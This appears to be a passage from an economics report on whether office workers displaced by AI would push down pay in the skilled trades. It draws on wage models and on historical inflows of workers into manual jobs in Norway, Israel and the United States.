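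Carpena and Galle illustrate the model with σ = 1.95, η = 1.34 and κ = 2.9, which makes the fraction 0.61 / 3.85, or about 0.16. If AI makes office work 10% cheaper relative to trade work, office pay falls by about 1.6% relative to trade pay. With κ at its minimum of 1, it would fall by 3.1%.

One estimate of how easily people change occupation uses census data on 270 groups of American workers between 2000 and 2007. It separates moves between routine and non-routine work from moves within each kind, because a clerk may switch to another routine job more easily than to a non-routine one such as mechanic. For moves between the two kinds, the elasticity (higher means people move more easily) was 5.4 for workers under 33, 3.0 for those aged 33 to 46 and 1.4 for older workers. For moves within each kind, it fell from 4.7 in the youngest group to 2.9 in the oldest. The estimates for younger workers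 have wide margins of error, but the pattern fits what apprenticeships demand. A 23-year-old graduate is more likely to enter a trade than a 50-year-old payroll manager, who is more likely to stay in office work for less pay.

Carpena and Galle based the size of the AI shock on an experiment in which management consultants finished tasks 25.1% faster with GPT-4. They scaled this gain for each occupation by how many of its tasks language models can help with. Real pay then rises in all nine groups, because AI makes goods and services cheaper. Mechanics and transport workers gain the most, at 4.8%, while administrative workers gain about 3.6% and scientific technicians 3.5%.

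In this model, the biggest and smallest pay gains across occupations differ by only 1.3 percentage points. Administrative workers and technicians are far more exposed to AI than mechanics, but enough people change occupation to even out most of the difference this would make to pay. Technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5%, while that of mechanics and transport workers rises by almost 1.5%. Pay in the trades still rises, but by less than it would have if nobody had moved into them.

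The result is encouraging for tradespeople, but it depends on customers being much more responsive to price than they seem to be in most trades. Carpena and Galle set η at 1.34 for every occupation, and labour's share of cost at 76%. With those figures and their average σ, the Hicks-Marshall formula gives an ε_D of about 1.5, more than three times the 0.45 used above. A 10% inflow would then lower pay by 5% instead of 10.5%. An η of 1.34 is plausible for kitchen work but far too high for repairing burst pipes.

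The inflow is also small. The 1.5% rise in employment share is less than the 2.1% inflow that would result if AI displaced 2% of knowledge workers and a quarter of them sought trade work. AI has also advanced a great deal since GPT-4 was released in 2023. The model leaves out five-year apprenticeships, and its nine groups are too broad to isolate electricians.

### When AI makes skilled work easier

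Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, predict larger gains, with the largest going to the lowest-paid workers. In their model, AI can speed up a task, take it over completely, or simplify it so that someone with less skill can do it. Workers differ in manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills, and choose occupations partly for what they can learn there.

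In the moderate scenario, AI takes over 22% of tasks. Average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%. Most of the wage increase comes from people working faster. Inequality falls because of simplification, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that used to be out of reach. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

Althoff and Reichardt had language models rate how far AI lowers the skill each task needs, and the models predicted the smallest reductions for maintaining, repairing and installing equipment. AI therefore lowers the skill barrier to desk work more than to plumbing. Someone who might have become a plumber could become an engineering technician instead, which would reduce the number of people entering the trades. Job adverts give the ratings some support, because since 2022 employers have asked for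 less specialist expertise in the occupations where the models predicted the largest reductions.

Total pay in construction and extraction rises by about 50%, one of the largest gains, while total pay in office support falls. Total pay is the number of workers multiplied by their average wage, so it can grow a lot when many people join, and the increase doesn't mean that each electrician gets a 50% raise.

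The average wage gain also depends heavily on the cost of adopting AI. Althoff and Reichardt estimate this cost at roughly a quarter of a worker's output, based on 2024 data on who used AI at work. Including it shrinks the average gain from 28% to 0.3%, although the pay ratio still falls by 15%. The cost will probably fall as firms gain experience, so 0.3% may describe the early years better than the long run.

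The model seems to understate the cost of moving into a licensed trade. It gives every move between its 93 occupation groups the same cost, equivalent to a 29% wage loss in the year of the move, whether an accountant becomes a bookkeeper or an electrician. Any pay lost because the worker lacks the right skills is counted separately. But a payroll manager who takes a typical electrical apprenticeship instead of her next best office job gives up about 44% of her pay for five years. If moving into the trades costs that much, fewer people will do it, which protects tradespeople but leaves more displaced workers with low pay or no job.

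### Why pay rises in both models

Both models predict gains because AI makes the economy richer while people keep most of the work. In these models, workers who leave a shrinking occupation find another job, and nobody spends less out of fear of losing one. Althoff and Reichardt leave out unemployment. Carpena and Galle add it in an extended version, but the employment rate rises by 2.6% in that version. Both models also assume that customers readily shift their spending towards whatever becomes cheaper, with an elasticity of 1.57 in Althoff and Reichardt and 1.34 in Carpena and Galle.

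The income from AI also returns to people who spend it. In Carpena and Galle's model, machines sell for what they cost to make, so no AI company keeps a large profit.

Carpena and Galle's illustrations show that the gains aren't guaranteed. In an example with three occupations, AI improves the machines in one occupation by 10%, and real pay there falls if σ is about 2 or higher. Nobody has measured σ directly for language models. Carpena and Galle inferred values between 0.9 and 3 from older technologies and from how people use Claude, so some occupations in their main results are above that level. Pay still rises in those occupations because AI improves many others at the same time.

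### If AI replaces far more work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, consider what happens as AI takes over more of the work that people can do remotely. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as the trades. In their model, workers move freely between the two, so everyone earns the same wage.

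In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages first rise and then fall. At first, AI makes the economy more productive, and the physical sector can absorb the people who leave offices. Later, so many people have moved that each additional worker adds less. A firm with ten vans and ten plumbers gets a lot from its eleventh plumber if AI has brought in more orders, but not much from its thirtieth if it still has ten vans. They therefore recommend investing in physical equipment while automation proceeds, and perhaps slowing automation down.

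Whether wages eventually fall depends partly on how fast AI grows. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and then level off, because output grows faster than workers crowd into physical jobs. If it doubles only every two years and virtual products can easily replace physical ones, wages rise and then fall. Slow progress can therefore be worse for wages than fast progress, as long as robots can't do the physical work. But these results assume that workers move freely between sectors, which leaves out the problem of training. Fast progress makes that problem worse, because an economy that automates its offices in three years can't train electricians in the same time.

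*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages in general. In its model, AI lowers wages only if it replaces labour more readily than existing estimates suggest, although workers' share of total income starts to shrink well below that point. The existing estimates describe past technologies, so they are weak evidence about AI that could do nearly all of an accountant's job.

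If AI displaced half of all knowledge workers and a quarter of them sought trade work, the newcomers would equal 52% of today's trade workforce. The inflow formula is unreliable for a change this large, but with constant elasticities of 0.45 and 0.5, trade pay would fall by about 42%. If existing tradespeople had no better work to move to, it would fall by about 61%. To prevent any fall, customers would have to want 52% more trade work at today's prices. That could happen if AI made the economy 50% larger and people spent the extra income much as they spend their current income.

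Fewer people might also look for work. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar argues that people who receive enough income from owning AI companies, or from government payments, will choose to work less. A displaced lawyer with such an income would not need to become a plumber, so fewer people would enter the trades. But Chandar also warns of a "messy middle" in which people lose their jobs before this income reaches them. They would be most likely to turn to the trades during that period.

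Chandar would be surprised if AI still could not do most physical tasks in about 50 years. If AI could do those tasks, robots would limit tradespeople's pay even if no office workers entered the trades. If a robot could do a repair for $15 an hour, few customers would pay a plumber $40 for the same work, however scarce plumbers were.

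## What happened when many workers entered manual jobs

The predicted falls in trade pay depend on elasticities that nobody has measured for office workers who retrain. But economists have measured the effects of other large inflows into manual and service jobs. The newcomers were immigrants in Norway and Israel, while in two American cases they were US residents who moved down into these jobs because demand for their old skills had fallen.

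### Norway's open and licensed trades

In May 2004, the European Union admitted ten countries, including Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market, so it had to open its labour market to their citizens. Over the next ten years, immigrants' share of Norwegian employment rose from 8% to 16%. Many newcomers went into construction, where they could start painting or laying floors at once. Few became electricians or plumbers, because those trades required approved qualifications. Economists can therefore compare building workers who experienced the same booms but very different numbers of newcomers in their trades.

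*Immigration and Wages* (Bratsberg and Raaum, 2012) uses payroll records for about 217,000 Norwegian-born construction workers to compare building activities that took in more immigrants with those that took in fewer. The records run from 1998 to 2005, so they cover only the start of the inflow that followed the EU's 2004 enlargement. Over those years, immigrants' share of the workforce doubled in carpentry firms and rose by half in painting firms, but hardly changed in electrical and plumbing firms. When the number of immigrants in one of the 16 activities rose by 10%, the pay of Norwegian-born workers there fell by about 0.6% relative to pay in the other activities.

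The 10% rise is measured against the number of immigrants already in the workforce, who made up only about 8.5% of it. In a trade of 1,000 people, that means eight or nine more immigrants, while an inflow of office workers equal to 10% of the trade would be 100 people. By the same estimate, 100 newcomers would lower pay by about 7%, more than ten times the drop estimated for a 10% rise in immigrants.

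That is a smaller fall than the 10.5% that the wage formula gave with a labour demand elasticity of 0.45 and a supply elasticity of 0.5. If AI displaced 5% of knowledge workers and a quarter of them sought trade work, trade pay would fall by 3.7% using the Norwegian estimate, compared with 5.5% using the formula. The true effect may be even smaller, because the payroll records omit some immigrants, such as those working for temporary agencies. If there were 50% more immigrants than the records show, a 10% inflow would lower pay by about 5%.

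On the other hand, the estimate compares trades, measuring how far painters' pay fell behind plumbers'. When painters become cheaper, builders can choose designs that need more painting. They have fewer such choices if every trade receives newcomers at once, so a general inflow could lower pay by more.

Bratsberg and Raaum found the effect only because they followed the same people over time. Comparing average pay would have made immigration look harmless, since low-paid painters were especially likely to leave, which raised the average for those who remained. Painters' average pay grew by 3.7% a year, but by only 2.7% excluding the early leavers.

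Bratsberg and Raaum tested whether the difference in pay arose because electricians and plumbers were becoming more valuable everywhere. They looked at people who had qualified in the same four trades (carpentry, painting, plumbing and electrical work) but worked outside construction, for example in factories or utilities. These workers' pay showed no link to the number of immigrants in the matching building trade, which is good evidence that the newcomers caused most of the difference.

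Of the Norwegian-born workers employed in construction before 2001, 27% had left the industry by 2005. Half of those who left had another job, 36% were receiving welfare benefits, and the rest had neither. Where immigrants' share grew more, workers were more likely to end up on benefits or without work, but no more likely to move to another job. Bratsberg and Raaum don't claim that immigration caused these exits. If it did, some of the workers whose departure limits the fall in pay in the wage formula would be people who stopped working altogether.

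### Who gained from cheaper painters

Customers seem to have gained part of what workers lost, through lower prices. Among the eight building activities with official price indices, prices rose 50% to 100% faster in those with no growth in immigrant labour than in those that came to rely on it more. A 10% rise in the number of immigrants was associated with prices about 1.1% lower, a larger effect than the one on pay. Bratsberg and Raaum suggest that firms saved both by paying existing workers less and by hiring newcomers who earned even less.

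The price evidence is much weaker than the wage evidence. Excluding electrical work and plumbing shrinks the estimated effect by two-thirds. The price indices are also based largely on labour and material costs rather than customers' bills, so lower wages would lower the indices even if contractors kept the whole saving.

### Norway after enlargement

*Labour Immigration and Union Strength* (Finseraas, Røed and Schøne, 2018) followed Norwegian building workers until 2013. By then, immigrants held close to half the jobs in several unlicensed trades. The study grouped native men by vocational training. Three-quarters of trained plumbers worked in licensed occupations, compared with 2% of a group that included painters and carpenters.

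Among men who stayed in the same job, hourly earnings in the unprotected group fell an average of about 2% behind those in the protected group after 2004. The gap grew from 0.9% in 2004–08 to 4.6% in 2009–13.

Finseraas and colleagues also followed everyone who had worked in construction in 2003, including those who later left the industry. By 2013, unprotected workers had been employed for about four months less than protected ones. The team also estimated that each ten-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of a trade lowered hourly earnings by nearly 8%, almost exactly what Bratsberg and Raaum's estimate implies. The agreement is reassuring, but both teams relied on the same licensing rules, so any error those rules introduced would affect both results.

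These losses occurred even though Norway extended collectively agreed minimum pay rates to all building workers, in five counties from 2005 and nationwide from 2007. According to FES's *Labour Migration to Norway*, this raised pay for the lowest-paid construction workers, while immigration seems to have held down pay for higher-paid workers. Without these minimums, the lowest-paid workers might have lost more.

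A study of the whole economy found a much smaller effect. *Opening the Floodgates* (Bratsberg, Moxnes and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,184 occupations between 2005 and 2014. Because immigrants also choose occupations where pay is rising, the study predicted the inflow into each occupation from the jobs that people from the same countries had held before. A 10% increase in an occupation's labour supply lowered its pay by 1.2%, against 7% in the construction study. The effect is probably smaller because employers can easily swap workers between such narrow occupations, but can't replace a plumber with a painter. The 7% figure is therefore the better guide to an inflow into a whole trade.

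Bratsberg and colleagues also estimated how immigrants' spending affected wages. In their model, this spending raised real wages by 2% in an occupation that no immigrants entered, and it outweighed the extra competition in 73% of occupations. Natives' real incomes hardly changed on average, but earlier immigrants lost income because they worked in the occupations that newcomers joined. The estimated gain from spending is less certain than the estimated loss from competition, because the model assumes that all earnings are spent in the economy.

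### Soviet engineers in Israel

The immigrants who came to Israel in the 1990s more closely resemble displaced knowledge workers, because many were professionals who had to take manual work. After the Soviet Union lifted its limits on emigration in 1989, many Jews left, and most could go only to Israel. By 1995, 610,100 had arrived, raising Israel's population by 13.6%. Those who came in the first years had 14.5 years of schooling on average. *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union* (Eckstein and Weiss, 2001) reports that 57,400 of those who arrived before the end of 1993 called themselves engineers, while Israel had 30,200 engineers in 1989.

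Immigrants from the Soviet Union had most commonly worked there as engineers, managers, physicians and teachers, but Israel had far too few professional jobs for them. Their most common occupations in Israel were service worker, welder and housemaid.

Friedberg (2001), in *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*, found no harm to the pay of existing Israeli workers. In the 1997 draft, a simple comparison of pay in 1989 and 1994 showed that an inflow of immigrants equal to 10% of an occupation went with a fall of 3% to 4% in Israelis' hourly pay. But immigrants may have ended up in jobs where pay would have grown slowly anyway. Friedberg therefore used their old Soviet occupations to predict which occupations they would enter in Israel, since a Soviet engineer's career choice couldn't have depended on Israeli wages. The new estimate was a gain of about 7%, with a margin of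 error running from a loss of 1% to a gain of 15%.

Friedberg's result is weak evidence about manual trades. Immigrants' previous occupations help predict who became an engineer or doctor in Israel, but few of the new welders and housemaids had done that work before. The method is therefore least informative about the jobs where the inflow was largest. In professional work, newcomers could also help existing staff. Friedberg mentions anecdotal evidence from medicine and technology firms that immigrants filled junior posts and pushed Israelis up into supervisory ones.

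Later research suggests that immigration lowers natives' pay temporarily. In *The Dynamic Impact of Immigration on Natives' Labor Market Outcomes*, Cohen-Goldner and Paserman (2004) tried to separate short-run from long-run effects. In their 2011 version, a 10% rise in immigrants' share lowered natives' pay by 1% to 3% at first, and the effect faded after four to seven years.

Investment helps explain why pay recovered. Eckstein and Weiss found that Israel's capital, meaning its stock of buildings and machines, caught up with the larger workforce after a delay. When they counted newcomers as less productive at first, capital per worker stayed roughly constant. The immigrants also needed homes, and the state gave them subsidised mortgages or help with rent. Their need for housing increased demand for building work while some of them joined building crews.

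### How far the engineers climbed back

*Labor Mobility of Immigrants* (Cohen-Goldner and Eckstein, 2008) followed 419 of the men for up to five years. It describes them as an extreme example of prime-age workers who have lost their jobs, which makes the study unusually relevant to displaced office workers. In the Soviet Union, 68% had held white-collar jobs. After a year in Israel, 23% were unemployed. After two and a half years, unemployment was close to 10%, but more than 60% of the men were in manual jobs, and that share stayed as high for almost two more years. Not many moved into white-collar work until the fifth year, for which the study has few observations.

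The men's Soviet education had no direct effect on their pay, but it raised their chances of being offered a white-collar job. Retraining for white-collar work doubled those chances. Retraining for manual work raised potential earnings by about 13% for a third of the men and did not raise them for the rest. Similarly, an accountant's degree might help her get an interview with a contractor but not raise her pay once she is pulling cable.

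Age at arrival made a large difference in the long run. *The Immigration from the Former Soviet Union to Israel* (Cohen Goldner, Eckstein and Weiss, 2015) tracked the early arrivals until 2009. After 19 years, only 41% of working graduates who had arrived between the ages of 41 and 55 had white-collar jobs. People who arrived at 15 to 18 and went to college in Israel did as well as native graduates. Graduates who came as adults narrowed the pay gap with natives but never closed it.

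Early raises were still large. Eckstein and Weiss estimated that immigrants' wages grew 6.4% a year over their first five years. They predicted that a highly skilled man who arrived at 30 would start on 60% of a similar Israeli's wage and reach 84% by 55. They attribute half of this growth to employers paying more over time for the schooling and experience that immigrants had brought. Cohen-Goldner and Eckstein didn't find this gain in their smaller sample. Strong demand for skilled workers may have helped. *Technology Trade and Adjustment* cites evidence that skilled workers' pay advantage in Israel rose during the 1990s, even though so many educated people had arrived. An accountant displaced by AI could instead find that demand for her old skills keeps falling while she waits for a chance to return.

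### American routine workers who moved into services

Computers displaced many American clerks and machine operators before language models appeared. David Autor and David Dorn (2013) used census data for 722 local labour markets to study where such workers went. Among workers with no more than a high-school education, the share of hours worked in service occupations, such as cleaning, catering, security and personal care, rose from 12.9% in 1980 to 19.8% in 2005. Yet real hourly pay in these occupations rose by about 11%. Service work grew fastest in places that had depended most on routine jobs.

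Their model explains how pay can rise in an occupation that displaced workers are joining. Cheaper computers replace routine workers, who then compete for service jobs. But computers also make goods cheaper and more plentiful. Customers who don't regard another television as a substitute for a haircut spend some of what they save on haircuts, and this pulls service pay up. In the long run, service pay rises relative to routine pay if:

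1/*c* > 1 − (σ − 1) / (σ × β)

Here σ measures how readily employers swap routine workers for computers, and *c* measures how readily customers swap services for goods. β is the combined share of routine work and computers in the cost of making goods. If β is 1, the condition is that σ exceeds *c*, meaning that employers replace routine workers more readily than customers give up services for goods. If β is 0.5 and σ is 1.25, service pay rises as long as *c* is below about 1.7. Service pay also keeps up with the pay of managers and professionals only if *c* is no higher than 1.

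The trades would probably meet these conditions. AI may easily replace accountants, but people would still need plumbers however cheap tax advice became. In the model, though, someone always spends the income that computers create, and displaced workers always find jobs. An electrician also needs far more training than a cleaner. If the gains from AI went to people who spent little on trade work, or if apprenticeships were full, the model's favorable result might not follow.

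Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt (2013) objected that the timing doesn't fit Autor and Dorn's account. Service employment grew most in the 2000s, when low-paid workers' wages did poorly. Those wages had grown strongly in the late 1990s, when unemployment was very low. On this view, the overall labour market affected cleaners' pay more than technology did. Autor and Dorn's local comparisons are still good evidence that displaced workers moved into services, but weaker evidence that the move will leave pay unharmed.

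### Graduates who moved down after 2000

In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016), Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand used national household surveys to track which jobs people with different levels of education held. They found that managerial, professional and technical work grew quickly until about 2000, then stopped growing relative to the population. Meanwhile, the share of American adults aged 25 or over with a college degree kept rising, from about 26% in 2000 to 30% in 2010.

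Graduates took jobs that less educated people used to do. Those people moved into lower-skilled jobs, and some stopped working. The share of American adults with a job fell from 64.4% in 2000 to 58.5% in 2010, though the financial crisis caused much of that fall. Beaudry, Green and Sand think demand for skilled workers fell because firms needed many of them to build computer systems in the 1990s and fewer to run them afterwards, just as a data centre needs far more electricians before it opens than after.

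Their evidence consists of national trends and lacks a protected comparison group like Norway's electricians. The housing crash and competition from Chinese factories also hurt less educated workers in those years. It also wasn't new for graduates to do jobs that don't require a degree. Jaison Abel, Richard Deitz and Yaqin Su (2014) found that 44% of recent graduates did so in 2012, up from 34% in 2001 but close to the share in the early 1990s.

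The graduates also went mostly into clerical, sales and service work, so their effect on the trades is uncertain. But if contractors prefer graduates, as shop managers apparently did, an inflow may most hurt the school-leavers who never get an apprenticeship, and they wouldn't be counted in any measure of tradespeople's pay.

### How the inflows compare

The last row of the table uses the scenario in which AI displaces 5% of knowledge workers and a quarter of them seek trade work.

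| Inflow | Size and speed | Barriers | Newcomers' spending | Demand | Existing workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian construction | From 8% of workers in 1999 to 11% in 2005; near half in some open trades by 2013 | High in electrical work and plumbing, low in painting | Some, but many kept their main home abroad | Mostly strong | Pay about 7% lower for a 10% inflow |
| Israel | Population up 13.6% by 1995 | Low in manual jobs, high in professions | Large, with state help | Growing | Perhaps a small, temporary fall in pay |
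| US routine workers | Service share of less educated workers' hours up by half in 25 years | Very low | None added, but other customers grew richer | Growing | Service pay rose |
| US graduates | Graduates' share of adults up four points in ten years | Low | None added | Weak | Less educated people moved down or out of work |
| Office workers displaced by AI | 5.2% of trade jobs, over two to ten years | High in licensed trades | Falls | Uncertain | Pay about 4% lower on the Norwegian estimate |

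The Norwegian inflow is the best guide to pay because immigrants entered actual building trades, and a protected group in the same market provides a comparison. Immigrants' share of painting and carpentry grew by a little over one percentage point a year before 2005. That pace is between the slow and fast cases for displaced American office workers, who would add 0.5% a year to trade employment if they entered the trades over ten years and 2.6% if they did so over two.

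When workers arrive faster, investment has less time to catch up. In Israel, immigration raised the population by 7.6% in about two years, and the stock of capital lagged behind. The inflow into American service work was spread over 25 years, which left more time for investment to adjust.

### How displaced office workers would differ

Immigrants add customers as well as workers, whereas displaced office workers were already customers and now have less to spend. In Israel's case, if a 13.6% larger population needs 13.6% more building and repair work, the trades can take in 13.6% more people with no fall in pay. If the same inflow brought no new customers, pay would fall by about 14% under the wage formula.

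The difference between immigrants and displaced office workers is smaller when all the newcomers enter the trades. If 652,000 immigrants joined the American trades, they would increase the country's workforce by about 0.4%, and probably demand for trade work by a similar amount. By the formula, trade pay would fall by 5.1%. If 652,000 office workers came instead and demand didn't change, it would fall by 5.5%. It would fall by 6.3% if displaced workers and their frightened colleagues also cancelled enough work to eliminate 98,000 trade jobs, the combined loss from two of the earlier estimates of lost spending.

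Unlike immigration, AI might make existing customers more productive. If other households became richer as a result and spent enough of the gain on their homes, displaced office workers could enter a growing market, as American routine workers did. A 6% rise in demand for trade work would cancel the 6.3% fall. The Norwegian and Israeli evidence can't show how likely such a rise is.

Some immigrants also leave when work is scarce. Science Norway's *Immigrant workers undermine wage growth* reports that Swedes came to Norway when its economy was strong and tended to go home when it weakened, which stabilised pay. An American accountant who becomes an electrician has no other labour market to return to if construction slumps, and her old profession may have shrunk.

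The same article reports that immigrants from Sweden and other Nordic countries held down Norwegians' pay more than immigrants from poor countries outside Europe did, because they competed more directly for the same jobs. Displaced office workers speak the customer's language and know how local firms operate, so once trained they would also be close competitors. But unlike many Polish carpenters, they would arrive without a trade. Their effect on qualified workers' pay would build up over several years, much as the gap in Norway did.

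Norway's licensing rules kept out foreigners far more than locals. In 2005, 23% of trained electricians employed in electrical firms had recently worked outside construction, so Norwegians who already had the certificate could move into electrical work whenever pay was good. Displaced office workers would start without a certificate, like the immigrants, but they could earn one through an apprenticeship. Licensing would therefore protect American electricians for only a few years.
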